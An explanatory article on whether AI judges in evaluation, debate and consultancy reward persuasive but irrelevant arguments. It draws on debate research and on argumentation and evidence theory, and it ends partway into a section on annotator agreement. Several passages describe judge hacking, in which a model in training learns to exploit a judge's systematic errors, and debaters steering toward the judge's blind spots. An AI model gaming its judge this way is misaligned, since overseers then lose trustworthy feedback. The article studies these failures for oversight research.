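# Whether AI judges reward persuasive but irrelevant arguments

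## AI judges, debate and the problem of irrelevant persuasion

An AI judge is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that evaluates text by picking a winner, giving a score or deciding which answer is correct. Developers now widely use AI judges to rank model outputs, fill public leaderboards and help train other models, as Yagubyan notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). They use them mostly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. But an AI judge may reward an argument for being persuasive even when it is irrelevant to the question. An argument is irrelevant if, even when everything in it is true, it gives no reason to prefer one answer over another.

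### What an AI judge does

In the simplest setting, the judge scores a single answer to a question. It may also get a reference solution or a marking scheme. The judges in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) award points to exam answers this way, using written criteria with defined levels.

Researchers have mostly studied a second setting, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This setting doesn't require an absolute scale, but it also leaves "better" undefined, so an answer can win because it is longer or smoother, even if nobody meant to reward those qualities.

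In the third setting, two AI debaters defend opposing answers, and the judge reads the debate and decides which answer is correct. The judge may know much less than the debaters, and the debaters are trying to win.

The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, then the strongest judge available, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But on ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to 3 of 20. The test was small and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows that the answers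 a judge reads can mislead it even when it can solve the problem itself.

### Debate and consultancy

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, later ran a version with AI models in every role. The procedure goes like this:

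1. **Question.** The debaters and the judge receive a question. Experimenters usually supply two possible answers, one of them correct.
2. **Answers.** In the 2018 proposal each debater states its own answer, and both may state the same one. Most experiments since then assign opposing answers, so that somebody has to defend the wrong one.
3. **Rounds.** The debaters make short statements, either in turn or simultaneously, and respond to what the other has already said. Kenton and colleagues used three rounds by default.
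4. **Verdict.** The judge reads the transcript and decides who wins.
5. **Reward.** The winner gains what the loser loses. In training, each debater learns to raise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues had a human judge in mind, who would be given an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A judge who followed this instruction perfectly would give irrelevant arguments no weight, because a true remark that has nothing to do with the question isn't useful in answering it. But Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so from the start they also suggested training models to predict human verdicts and letting those models judge most debates.

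Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI with no opponent argues for one answer and the judge can question it before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. A coin flip decides whether the consultant defends the right answer or the wrong one.

Their experiment used human debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read, and debaters could show the judges only short quotations. Judges answered correctly 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, where only one speaker argues. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the difference disappeared. In 52% of the human consultancies where the judge answered wrongly, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and the judge had no second speaker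 to point out what was missing.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with AI judges, and debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. But they note that consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Compared with a judge answering the question alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and otherwise helped little or not at all.

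They also examined "open" consultancy, where the consultant defends the answer it would have chosen anyway. The judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Ordinary chatbot use looks much like this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. A more skilled consultant doesn't obviously help, either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

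### Why debate needs a judge who ignores irrelevant material

Debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An opponent can refute a false story by finding one fact that contradicts it, so a liar has to keep the story consistent with every fact the opponent raises. If this is true, true claims are easier to defend than false ones, even before a judge who could not have found the answer alone, and a debater's best strategy for winning is to be honest.

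The theoretical support comes from an analogy with computational complexity. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm H that reads the question q and the debate, and outputs 1 if the first debater, Alice, should win. In a two-step debate Alice makes a statement x and her opponent Bob replies with y. Alice can force a win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. Irving and colleagues show that, with enough rounds and perfect play, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

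The proof, however, uses a judge H chosen to check the last small step correctly. Suppose instead that H gives weight to irrelevant material. Alice then no longer needs a statement that supports her answer. She needs only a statement x after which H outputs 1 whatever Bob says, and x may be true. If it is, Bob has no lie to refute. All he can do is object that x is irrelevant, and this works only if the judge can see that it is. A judge with this weakness can therefore make debate fail even where lies are easy to refute.

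Irving and colleagues noticed a related problem with their procedure, which lets a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. If Bob makes two points, one of them emotionally convincing, and Alice shows that the other was misleading, the judge should side with Alice but "may be tempted to still believe the convincing point."

The evidence on whether truth has an advantage is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that every debater model did better when arguing for the correct answer, but they caution that the models' honesty training may have hampered the ones told to defend a falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a single AI adviser. Truth had little advantage, and only when people were already confident in their own answer. Without feedback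 on who had been right, an adviser that always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 48% of the time. Since there was no opposing adviser, this is closer to consultancy than debate and doesn't test the claim about refuting lies. Of the tactics the researchers coded, flattery correlated most strongly with success, though it is irrelevant to whether an answer is right. This may not be causal, since the advisers that flattered may have been persuasive in other ways.

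### True, relevant, sound, persuasive

Discussions of AI judges tend to run together four properties of an argument. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, supply an example that pulls them apart. Two debaters advise someone on where to go on vacation, one for Alaska and one for Bali, and the person prefers heat to cold. The debater for Alaska says:

> Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer.

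The reply is "It's January." The statement about Alaska is true and appeals to someone who likes warmth, but it is irrelevant to a trip this month.

*Truth* means that the statements match the facts. "Bali is freezing in January" is false, although it would matter a lot if it were true.

An argument is *relevant* if its statements, supposing they were true, would give a reason to prefer one answer. Relevance depends on the question, so the remark about Alaskan summers would be a good point if the question were where to go in July. Sharing a subject with the question doesn't make an argument relevant, since the remark is about Alaska, the weather and vacations but still doesn't help answer the original question. Argumentation theorists distinguish several kinds of irrelevance, depending on whether a premise is irrelevant to its own conclusion or the whole argument is irrelevant to the question.

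*Logical soundness* here means that the conclusion follows from the premises. (Philosophers often reserve "sound" for arguments that also have true premises, but truth is easier to track separately.) "One visitor got heatstroke in Bali last January, so every visitor will" is a bad inference even if the premise is true and relevant. "Alaska is warm in the summer, so there is a season when Alaska is warm" is logically sound, but irrelevant if nobody asked whether Alaska is ever warm.

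*Persuasiveness* is an argument's effect on a particular judge. The same argument can persuade one judge but not another, so its persuasiveness can't be determined from the argument alone. A judge might find a nice description of a fjord more persuasive than a table of monthly temperatures, even though the table would be true, relevant and decisive.

The distinction matters for reading experiments, because adding material to an answer usually changes several things at once. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. Of the three judges they tested, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The padding was on topic and neither false nor badly reasoned. It resembled irrelevant material in that it gave the judge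 no new reason to prefer the answer, but it also made the answer longer. The result therefore doesn't show whether an irrelevant argument would persuade a judge if it were the same length as a relevant one.

### How a judge's error becomes a training signal

A wrong verdict from an AI judge misranks a model on a leaderboard, but in training it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. When the reward comes from an AI judge, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

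*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which one model solves a maths problem, a copy of that model criticises the solution, and a judge votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes go to the solver, it receives 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

Suppose the solver writes two equally wrong solutions, and the second includes a true but irrelevant remark that wins two extra votes. The first solution earns 4/8 = 0.5 and the second earns 6/8 = 0.75, so training makes the solver more likely to write solutions like the second. The critic's reward drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so training also makes the critic less likely to give the same kind of reply, even if its reply was exactly right. Such remarks can become more common without either model intending to mislead anyone.

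The scoring rule in the human debates of Michael and colleagues also rewarded debaters for persuading the judge. A debater's score was log₂ p, where p is the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. Moving the judge from 50% to 80% raised the score from −1 to about −0.32, however the debater did it. The rule had no separate term for truth or relevance, so these affected the score only to the extent that the judge cared about them.

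Judge hacking occurs when a model in training earns reward by exploiting its judge's errors instead of giving better answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw it emerge quickly in a model trained without a critic. It is hard to catch in the cases that matter most, when developers use an AI judge because they have no answer key. Without a key, a rising reward looks like progress even if the answers aren't improving.

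### Systematic judge error

When Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models repeat identical comparisons, their verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average. To the extent that such flips are random, they favour no particular kind of argument and cancel out over many training examples. But if a judge's errors always favour the same kind of argument, they do not cancel out, and a model can learn to trigger them.

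Irving and Askell raised this concern about human judges in 2019. They wrote that debaters learn only to win, and have no motive to be truthful apart from what the judge rewards. Debate therefore helps a strong judge follow reasoning that the judge could not have produced alone, but it worsens a weak judge's biases, because the best debater may be one that exploits them with "convincing but wrong arguments." They suspected that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they called this only an intuition and did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

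Irving and Askell's own informal trials gave some reason for caution. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who sat in picked the lying debater after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. A judge who misunderstands the question can't tell which arguments are relevant to it. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to test how good people are at judging, whether training improves them, and whether restricting what debaters may say would help.

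The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has taken up this programme. Its research agenda on cognitive science treats systematic human error as a problem in its own right and lists questions it credits to Irving and Askell. It also notes that people may judge an expert's trustworthiness by surface features such as tone and confidence. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues that comes partly from the same institute, adds that irrelevant alternatives can shift people's preferences between two options, and that such distortions contaminate the feedback used to develop production AI systems.

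UK AISI's alignment team calls systematic human error "a major problem for the correctness of debate outputs." In one post, the team assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. That fraction depends on which questions are counted. A judge might err on 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters choose what to put before the judge, and they may steer towards that 1%. The judge's average accuracy on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy in a debate.

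The proposed repair lets one debater overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions, so the other can win only with an argument that survives that many errors. In theory, this works for debaters with unlimited computing power. A commenter asked how anyone would measure ε when there are no correct answers to check against. Someone replied with a suggestion to raise ε until the system can no longer do useful work and then lower it slightly, but admitted that this "isn't amazing."

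An AI judge that simulates human judges can add its own errors to theirs. UK AISI assumes this kind of judge in its May 2025 sketch of the argument a developer would need to make to show that a debate-trained system is safe. It asks for separate evidence that the human judges' errors are limited and that the model's departures from their judgments are limited too. The model may copy a preference for irrelevant arguments from human verdicts, or it may have one that people don't.

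## Theory: what makes an argument relevant or irrelevant

Aristotle's list of fallacies includes proving something that has nothing to do with the conclusion in dispute. Logic textbooks still call this *ignoratio elenchi*, roughly "misconception of refutation." Modern argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and how they should, offers several accounts of what is wrong with such arguments. Theorists broadly agree that an argument can share a subject with the question and still be irrelevant, but they disagree about what a relevant argument has to bear on and how strongly.

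### Relevance to the issue

*Relevance in Argumentation* (Walton, 2004) starts from the purpose of the objection "That's irrelevant!", which is to keep side issues from using up the limited time in a meeting. In one example, a university committee is deciding whether to keep the library open for two more hours on Sundays. Harry says that tuition fees should come down too. When a colleague objects, he explains that students who paid less could rent better rooms and study at home. Fees and places to study are connected, but Harry's point hardly helps the committee decide on the one proposal in front of it.

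Walton separates topical relevance, which only requires a shared subject, from material relevance. An argument is materially relevant if it "bears directly or strongly on the issue," enough to be worth detailed consideration. In an example he takes from Irving Copi's logic textbook, a legislator defends a particular housing bill by arguing that everyone should have decent housing. The speech and the bill are both about housing, but nobody in the chamber disputes the legislator's claim. They have to decide whether this bill would provide decent housing, and do it better than the alternatives. The speech might still win the vote, which Copi attributed to the audience transferring its approval of the speaker to the bill.

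Walton tests for material relevance by extending the argument forward and checking whether it can plausibly reach the proposition in dispute. From A, "if A then B" and "if B then C," we can reach C. The legislator starts from "everyone should have decent housing" and has to reach "we should pass this bill." One step between them is "this bill would provide decent housing," which the legislator has said nothing to support. Walton adds that the missing step may still be coming, so the chair of the debate may have to let the speaker continue for a while before ruling.

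The result of the test depends on what the conversation is for. Walton distinguishes six types of dialogue, including persuasion, negotiation, deliberation about what to do, and quarrelling. In an example he borrows from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, two friends who have been talking about gardening sit down in a restaurant. While one studies the menu, the other says that four neighbours have grown a certain rose from cuttings. This is good evidence about roses, but it is irrelevant to whether to order lamb chop or steak, which is now the issue.

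Arguments can stay relevant when one type of dialogue shifts to another. Lawyers question witnesses to get information and then use the answers to persuade a jury, and the answers are relevant because the questioning serves the persuasion. When a discussion turns into a quarrel, the arguments usually stop being relevant because the quarrel doesn't serve the discussion.

Walton admits that when relevance is tied to a set issue, a charge of irrelevance can be used to suppress a good argument. Suppose a meeting has to choose between two plans for dividing a disputed territory, and someone argues for adopting neither yet. The chair can correctly rule this off the agenda even if it is the wisest proposal. AI debates in which the experimenter supplies two answers have the same limitation. An argument that both answers are wrong gives the judge no reason to prefer one over the other, so it is irrelevant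 under the rules of that debate, even if it is correct.

### Inside the argument and outside it

The legislator's speech may be a perfectly good argument for its own conclusion. Other arguments aim at the right conclusion and offer nothing that supports it. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2014), in *Trust, relevance, and arguments*, give these two failures separate names:

- *Internal relevance* is the bearing of a premise on the conclusion it is meant to support.
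- *External relevance* is the bearing of the whole argument on the matter under discussion.

A flawless argument about the literary value of Gothic novels has internal relevance, but it has no external relevance for a family choosing where to go on vacation. "The hotel's owner sings beautifully, so the hotel is close to the beach" has the opposite problem. The family would like to know how close the beach is, but the owner's voice doesn't tell them. (Walton also uses the words "internal" and "external," but for a different contrast: between judging relevance by an agenda already set and judging it from outside that agenda.)

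Researchers who rate arguments by computer use a similar pair of terms. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveys theories of good argument and combines them into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. A premise has *local relevance*, which is close to internal relevance, if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the argument's conclusion. Argumentation has *global relevance*, which is close to external relevance, if it contributes to resolving the issue. The paper draws the first definition from informal logic textbooks and the second from Walton and from van Eemeren and Grootendorst.

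The match isn't exact, because Wachsmuth and colleagues let "other information" count towards global relevance. A text can therefore qualify by supplying a useful fact without arguing for anything. They also list credibility and emotional appeal as separate dimensions, grouped under how well a text persuades its audience. Under their scheme, a text can score high on emotional appeal and low on both kinds of relevance, and anyone who relies on an AI judge should worry about that combination.

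Later studies have kept the names of these dimensions but loosened some of the definitions. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) rewrote the definitions in plain language. In its version, reasons are locally relevant if, "assuming they are true," they explain why one could accept the conclusion. Its definition of global relevance is vaguer, requiring only that the reasons help resolve a discussion around the conclusion's topic.

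The judge's instructions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) define global relevance as contributing to "a high-quality understanding of the overall topic." This is close to topical relevance, since a good paragraph on the history of suspension bridges would meet that standard in a debate about whether one particular bridge was safe. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) stays closer to the 2017 taxonomy and describes global relevance as the ability to advance the discussion. Two studies can therefore both report scores for "global relevance" without measuring the same thing, even if annotators apply both definitions consistently.

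### The relevance rule

Pragma-dialectics, a theory developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, treats argument as an attempt to resolve a difference of opinion and sets rules for doing it well. Its relevance rule, quoted in *That's No Argument! The Ultimate Criticism?* (2014), forbids defending a standpoint with "argumentation that is not relevant to the standpoint." The rule also forbids non-argumentation, meaning moves that present no argument, such as saying "Any fool can see it" without giving a reason.

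Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in *The relevance problem in the analysis of argumentative texts*, define relevance as a relation between parts of a text that serves some goal. In argument, the goal is to resolve a disagreement, which they divide into four stages: the parties identify what they disagree about, settle their starting points, exchange arguments, and establish the outcome. A remark that is relevant at one stage can be useless at another. In a dispute about whether a bridge was safe, for example, the parties need to agree early on what "safe" means, but reopening that definition after the last argument would probably just delay the result.

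They also distinguish two things people mean when they call a remark irrelevant. One is that the listener can't see how it responds to what came before. For example, a student says she is torn between accounting and anthropology, and mentions Jim, who studied anthropology and now earns nothing. Her friend replies that he ran into Jim and they decided to play racquetball. Most people find this reply irrelevant as a contribution to the conversation.

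The other is that they understand the argument but it doesn't support the conclusion. For example, after a commission accused oil companies of an unlawful conspiracy over petrol prices, a woman wrote a letter saying this could not be true, because her husband had worked for one of the companies for 30 years and it had always been good to him. Her argument is easy to follow, but a company can treat its staff well and still conspire over prices. Fluent models rarely produce anything like the racquetball reply, so an AI judge will more often need to catch arguments like the one in the letter, which make sense as conversation but don't support their conclusion.

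Van Eemeren and Grootendorst warn against declaring a remark irrelevant too quickly. In one example, two men are carrying a piano to the second floor, and on the first floor the younger one complains that they will never make it. The older one replies, "Must we move this thing any further? Or would you rather leave it here?" He knows the answer to both questions, so they are pointless if taken literally. If he means them rhetorically, he is stating a position (we have to keep going) and giving an argument for it (we can't leave it here). But an analyst has to justify this kind of reading from the text and the situation. Otherwise, they note, the analyst could reconstruct anything as relevant.

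In *Assessing relevance* (2018), Fabrizio Macagno reconstructs the inferences that connect a remark to the issue. He then judges the strength of the connection by how many steps it takes, what kinds of argument they use and how acceptable the unstated premises are. Harry's point about tuition fees would be only weakly relevant to the library's opening hours, because connecting the two takes several doubtful steps.

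### A probabilistic test

For questions of fact, probability theory gives a sharper test. Let H be the hypothesis that an answer is correct, and let E be a piece of evidence. E bears on H only if

P(E | H) ≠ P(E | not-H),

that is, only if we would expect to see E more often, or less often, when the answer is correct than when it is wrong. Bayes' theorem shows why:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

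The left side is the odds on H after learning E, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*. If it equals 1, the odds do not change and E is irrelevant.

Take the question "Was the bridge safe to open in May?" and a judge who starts at 50%. Suppose inspectors pass 90% of safe bridges and 20% of unsafe ones. A passed inspection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and moves the judge to 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. Now suppose that 30% of safe bridges and 30% of unsafe ones have an even number of lamp posts on each side. The ratio is 1, and the lamp posts should leave the judge at 50%, however vividly a debater describes them. (All these numbers are invented.)

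A ratio below 1 means the evidence counts against H, so a debater arguing for H can damage their own case with relevant evidence. When a debate offers two specific answers, A and B, the judge should compare P(E | A) with P(E | B). Evidence that lowers the probability of both answers by the same factor doesn't help the judge choose between them.

The probabilities also depend on what the judge already knows. If a judge learns that the inspector put a red tag on the bridge, but red could equally well mean pass or fail, the judge has learned nothing about the bridge's safety. Knowing only that red means fail doesn't help either, but the two facts together are nearly decisive. The logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair made the same point without the mathematics, in a passage that Paglieri and Castelfranchi quote, when they said that relevance belongs to a premise taken together with other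 information. More information can also remove a premise's relevance. A builder's good reputation is some evidence of safety, but it may add almost nothing once the judge has the results of a thorough load test.

The test works poorly for mathematics, where AI judges are often used. A perfect reasoner already knows that 17 × 23 = 391, so pointing it out can't change its view on whether 391 is prime. Applied strictly, the test would make every correct proof irrelevant. The sensible fix is to use the probabilities of a judge with limited time and ability, to whom the multiplication shows that 391 is not prime. But then the same step can be relevant for one judge and redundant for another.

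It also helps little with some practical decisions. In another of Walton's cases, a committee has to decide whether to grant a dying man's request to be taken off life support. A doctor argues that intensive care for such patients costs over $30,000 on average and that the country might spend the money better on prevention. A colleague replies that this isn't relevant to the decision about this patient, and Walton thinks the committee could reasonably agree. The two doctors may agree about every probability and still disagree about which considerations the committee should count.

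A debater's choice of argument can also be evidence. If a debater defending the bridge talks only about its lamp posts, the judge may suspect that no inspection record supports that side. Paglieri and Castelfranchi note that we can blame a source for leaving out a relevant argument it knew about. So a judge who moves against a debater after reading irrelevant material hasn't necessarily made a mistake, although a judge who moves towards the debater because of that material has.

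### Relevant evidence that misleads

American courts define relevance in a way that combines several of these ideas. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable and that fact is of consequence in determining the case. Paglieri and Castelfranchi match the first condition to internal relevance and the second to external relevance. The first condition also restates the probabilistic test in words, since evidence changes the probability of a fact exactly when its likelihood ratio differs from 1.

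"Any tendency" is a much weaker requirement than Walton's material relevance. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 on an important fact is relevant under Rule 401, though it would rarely be worth prolonged discussion. Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof.

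Character evidence shows why courts want this power. Rule 404 generally bars the argument that the defendant is a bad person and therefore committed the crime. Walton thinks this argument often carries some weight, but jurors tend to give it far more than it deserves, so that it overshadows everything else. A defendant who denies it too strenuously can also look even guiltier.

Exceptions apply, for example, when a person's past acts bear on motive or intent, but these exceptions can be hard to apply. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial, the prosecution wanted to show that he had stalked and beaten Nicole Brown Simpson. The defence called this character evidence, and the prosecution replied that it showed a plan that ended in murder. The judge admitted most of it, relying on an earlier California ruling that favoured admitting evidence of previous assaults on the same victim in homicide cases.

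Apart from saving time, Rule 403 exists because juries can give relevant evidence more weight than it deserves. For example, they may treat evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 as if the ratio were 5. This is a different error from giving weight to irrelevant evidence, though both can produce the same wrong verdict. An experiment that adds an author's impressive job title to an answer might test for either error, depending on whether people with that title are more often right. Screening out only the irrelevant arguments in a debate would not stop AI judges from giving too much weight to relevant ones.

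### Fallacies of relevance

Textbooks collect the common kinds of irrelevant argument under the heading "fallacies of relevance." Walton finds four that almost always appear, usually under Latin names, and two more that often join them. Nearly all of them have legitimate relatives:

- **Personal attack** (*ad hominem*). The speaker attacks the opponent's character instead of the argument. If a case rests on a witness's word, though, evidence that the witness has lied is relevant.
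- **Appeal to pity** (*ad misericordiam*). A defendant's sad life doesn't show that he is innocent. After a conviction, it may be a good reason for a lighter sentence.
- **Appeal to force or fear** (*ad baculum*). A threat doesn't make a claim true. But when a judge threatens to fine someone for disrupting a trial, the fine is a relevant reason to stop.
- **Appeal to popularity** (*ad populum*). Many people can be wrong together. On the other hand, community values can matter in law, and agreement between independent sources is often evidence.
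- **Red herring.** The speaker changes the subject. Many textbooks treat this as the same thing as *ignoratio elenchi*.
- **Straw man.** The speaker refutes a position that the opponent doesn't hold. In Walton's example, Bob favours moderate pollution laws and Arlene attacks him for wanting to abolish private property.

There is no agreed list of fallacies of relevance. Walton counts eight in one widely used textbook and twelve in another, and cites the philosopher Charles Hamblin's complaint that the category had become a "rag bag" for any bad argument whose fault nobody could identify.

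Theorists also disagree about what makes these moves fallacious. Paglieri and Castelfranchi treat the four with Latin names as failures of internal relevance, because the premise doesn't support the conclusion. They treat red herrings and straw men as failures of external relevance, because the argument doesn't help answer the question, even if it is good.

The pragma-dialectical textbook chapter *Fallacies (1)* classifies fallacies differently. A personal attack breaks the "freedom rule," which protects each side's right to put its view forward, and a straw man breaks the "standpoint rule." Only irrelevant argumentation and rhetorical tricks break the relevance rule. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, rejects the ad hominem category. He notes that introductory textbooks usually count personal attacks as fallacies of relevance, and that they use the term for plain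 abuse, claims that the opponent is biased or has something to gain, and accusations of hypocrisy.

I would be a mistake, then, to detect irrelevance by matching arguments to a list.

It also goes against *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory*, in which Hinton and Wagemans (2025) argue that nobody should call an argument fallacious just because it resembles a classic bad example. They propose first describing what type of argument it is, without judging it, and then assessing it against norms for the process in which someone puts it forward, for its reasoning and for its language. They count an argument as a fallacy only if it fails this second step.

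In the first step, an assessor would identify "The chief engineer says the bridge is safe, so it is" as an appeal to an expert. In the second, the assessor could check what Hinton and Wagemans list as crucial for such arguments: the expert's qualifications, track record and personal reliability, and whether other experts agree. The same sentence could pass for one engineer and fail for another, whereas an AI judge told to ignore all appeals to authority would reject it in both cases.

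The two steps make it easier to see where assessors disagree, but they don't resolve the disagreement, because the norms themselves are in dispute. Hinton and Wagemans give the example of someone who evades the burden of proof. Walton's theory condemns this in a scientific discussion but may allow it in some legal settings, whereas pragma-dialectics condemns it everywhere. Some cases will be hard to judge under any theory. Van Eemeren, in *Reasonableness in Situated Discourse*, points out that fallacies are easy to miss because they can look very similar to sound moves, and that the criteria for telling them apart vary somewhat with the context.

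### When it is reasonable to assume relevance

A judge who is taken in by an irrelevant premise may have been following a sensible habit. Paglieri and Castelfranchi discuss this argument:

> All butterflies are short-lived; therefore, the Psittacula krameri is short-lived.

*Psittacula krameri* is a parakeet, but most readers will assume it is a species of butterfly, since otherwise the premise would have no point. This isn't carelessness in the ordinary sense, because the speaker implied that the premise was relevant by offering it as a reason, and readers trusted the speaker.

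Paglieri and Castelfranchi think that people take the link between premise and conclusion on trust all the time, and are often right to. People seldom need to state an argument when the link is already obvious, so the arguments they do make tend to have links that the listener can't immediately check. Demanding proof of every link would stop conversation. Paglieri and Castelfranchi therefore reject, for everyday conversation, Walton's presumption that an argument is irrelevant unless its proponent can show otherwise. They acknowledge that their claim about how often people rely on trust is speculative, and they offer no data for it.

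Whether it is reasonable to trust a speaker depends on how much the speaker knows, whether the speaker has a motive to mislead, and whether the two parties are cooperating or competing. It also depends on the argument. The Latin name makes the butterfly argument look plausible, but few people would trust the same argument about a species called "Be-Pop-A-Lula."

They think external relevance is different because everyone in a discussion usually knows what the question is and can see for themselves whether an argument addresses it. Saying "Trust me, this is relevant" gains a speaker a little time at most. They accept that audiences still fall for externally irrelevant appeals, such as a stirring call to indignation against an innocent minority, but they attribute this to the audience's own emotions and habits of thought rather than to trust in the speaker.

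If they are right, an AI judge in a debate lacks two of the usual grounds for trust, because debaters compete and, in training, earn reward for persuading the judge. The judge also often knows less than the debaters, which makes a link harder to check and more tempting to assume. An opponent can help by pointing out that the *Psittacula krameri* is a bird, but in consultancy there is no opponent. This suggests that a judge should be more suspicious of unexplained links in a debate or a consultancy than in ordinary conversation, and a model that has learned from ordinary conversation might not be.

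### Was the bridge safe to open in May?

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a bridge was safe to open in May. "Safe" means that the risk of structural failure under normal traffic was acceptably low. The debater who says it was safe brings up the inspection record, the engineer's prizes, the opponent's divorce, the bridge's length and its low cost. The other describes the horror of bridge collapses. Assume everything they say is true.

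| Material | Bearing on the answer | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection record from April | Relevant: safe bridges pass more often than unsafe ones | The bridge suffered serious damage after the inspection |
| The engineer's prizes | Weakly relevant if they were for structural work, and probably irrelevant if they were for appearance | The judge has to rely on the engineer's word, or already has full test results |
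| The opponent's divorce | Irrelevant | The opponent is giving evidence as a witness, and the former spouse owns the construction company |
| The horror of bridge collapses | Irrelevant to how likely this bridge was to fail | The debaters disagree about how much risk is acceptable |
| The bridge's length | Topically relevant only | Engineers had tested the design only on shorter bridges |
| The bridge's low cost | Irrelevant when offered as a merit | The builder saved money by using thinner steel |

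The inspection record passes every test. It supports the conclusion that the bridge was sound, and that conclusion answers the question. The strength of that support depends on how good the inspectors are, which the opponent may fairly challenge.

The prizes are the hardest item to classify. If prize-winning structural engineers build safe bridges a little more often than others, the prizes are relevant under Rule 401, and a judge may give them a little weight. They would probably fail Walton's test of material relevance in a debate where the inspection record is available. A judge who gave them as much weight as the inspection would make the kind of error that Rule 403 is meant to prevent.

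Mentioning the opponent's divorce is a personal attack. It is the clearest case of irrelevance in the table, because the divorce doesn't affect whether the opponent's arguments about steel and concrete are good. It could become relevant only if the judge had to rely on the opponent's word and the divorce bore on the opponent's honesty or motives.

The passage about collapses resembles another of Copi's examples, which Walton also examines. A prosecutor dwells on how horrible murder is, which angers the jury and makes it readier to convict. But murder is just as horrible if somebody else did it, so the speech isn't evidence of the defendant's guilt. Walton points out that the prosecutor might be leading up to a further claim, for instance that few people are capable of such a crime and that the defendant is one of them. The debater might likewise be leading up to the claim that a bridge needs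 a wider margin of safety than the builders allowed, which would be a relevant argument about acceptable risk. Until the debater makes that argument, the description gives the judge no reason to think that this bridge was unsound, because collapses are horrible whether it was or not.

The bridge's length is relevant only if a further premise connects it to the conclusion. A judge looking for a shared subject would accept it anyway, because it is about the bridge and sounds technical. If the debater added that nobody had tested the design on a span this long, the length would become relevant, but it would count against the debater's own side.

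A debater arguing about whether a bridge was safe could misuse its low cost in two ways. "The bridge was cheap, so the city got good value" is a reasonable argument, but it lacks external relevance because its conclusion doesn't address the question. "The bridge was cheap, so it was safe" does address the question, but it lacks internal relevance because the premise doesn't support the conclusion. If the debater mentions the low cost without drawing a conclusion, the judge and anyone labelling the transcript have to guess which argument the debater meant.

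## Annotation and measurement: labelling relevance and scoring a judge's errors

To measure how often a judge rewards irrelevant arguments, researchers first have to decide which arguments are irrelevant. People agree on this fairly well when they get a narrow question and detailed instructions, and much less well when they rate "relevance" in general. AI models have the same trouble. In an experiment, a mislabelled argument can make the judge's correct decision look like a mistake.

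### Do people agree about relevance?

The usual statistics, Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α, measure how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For κ the formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

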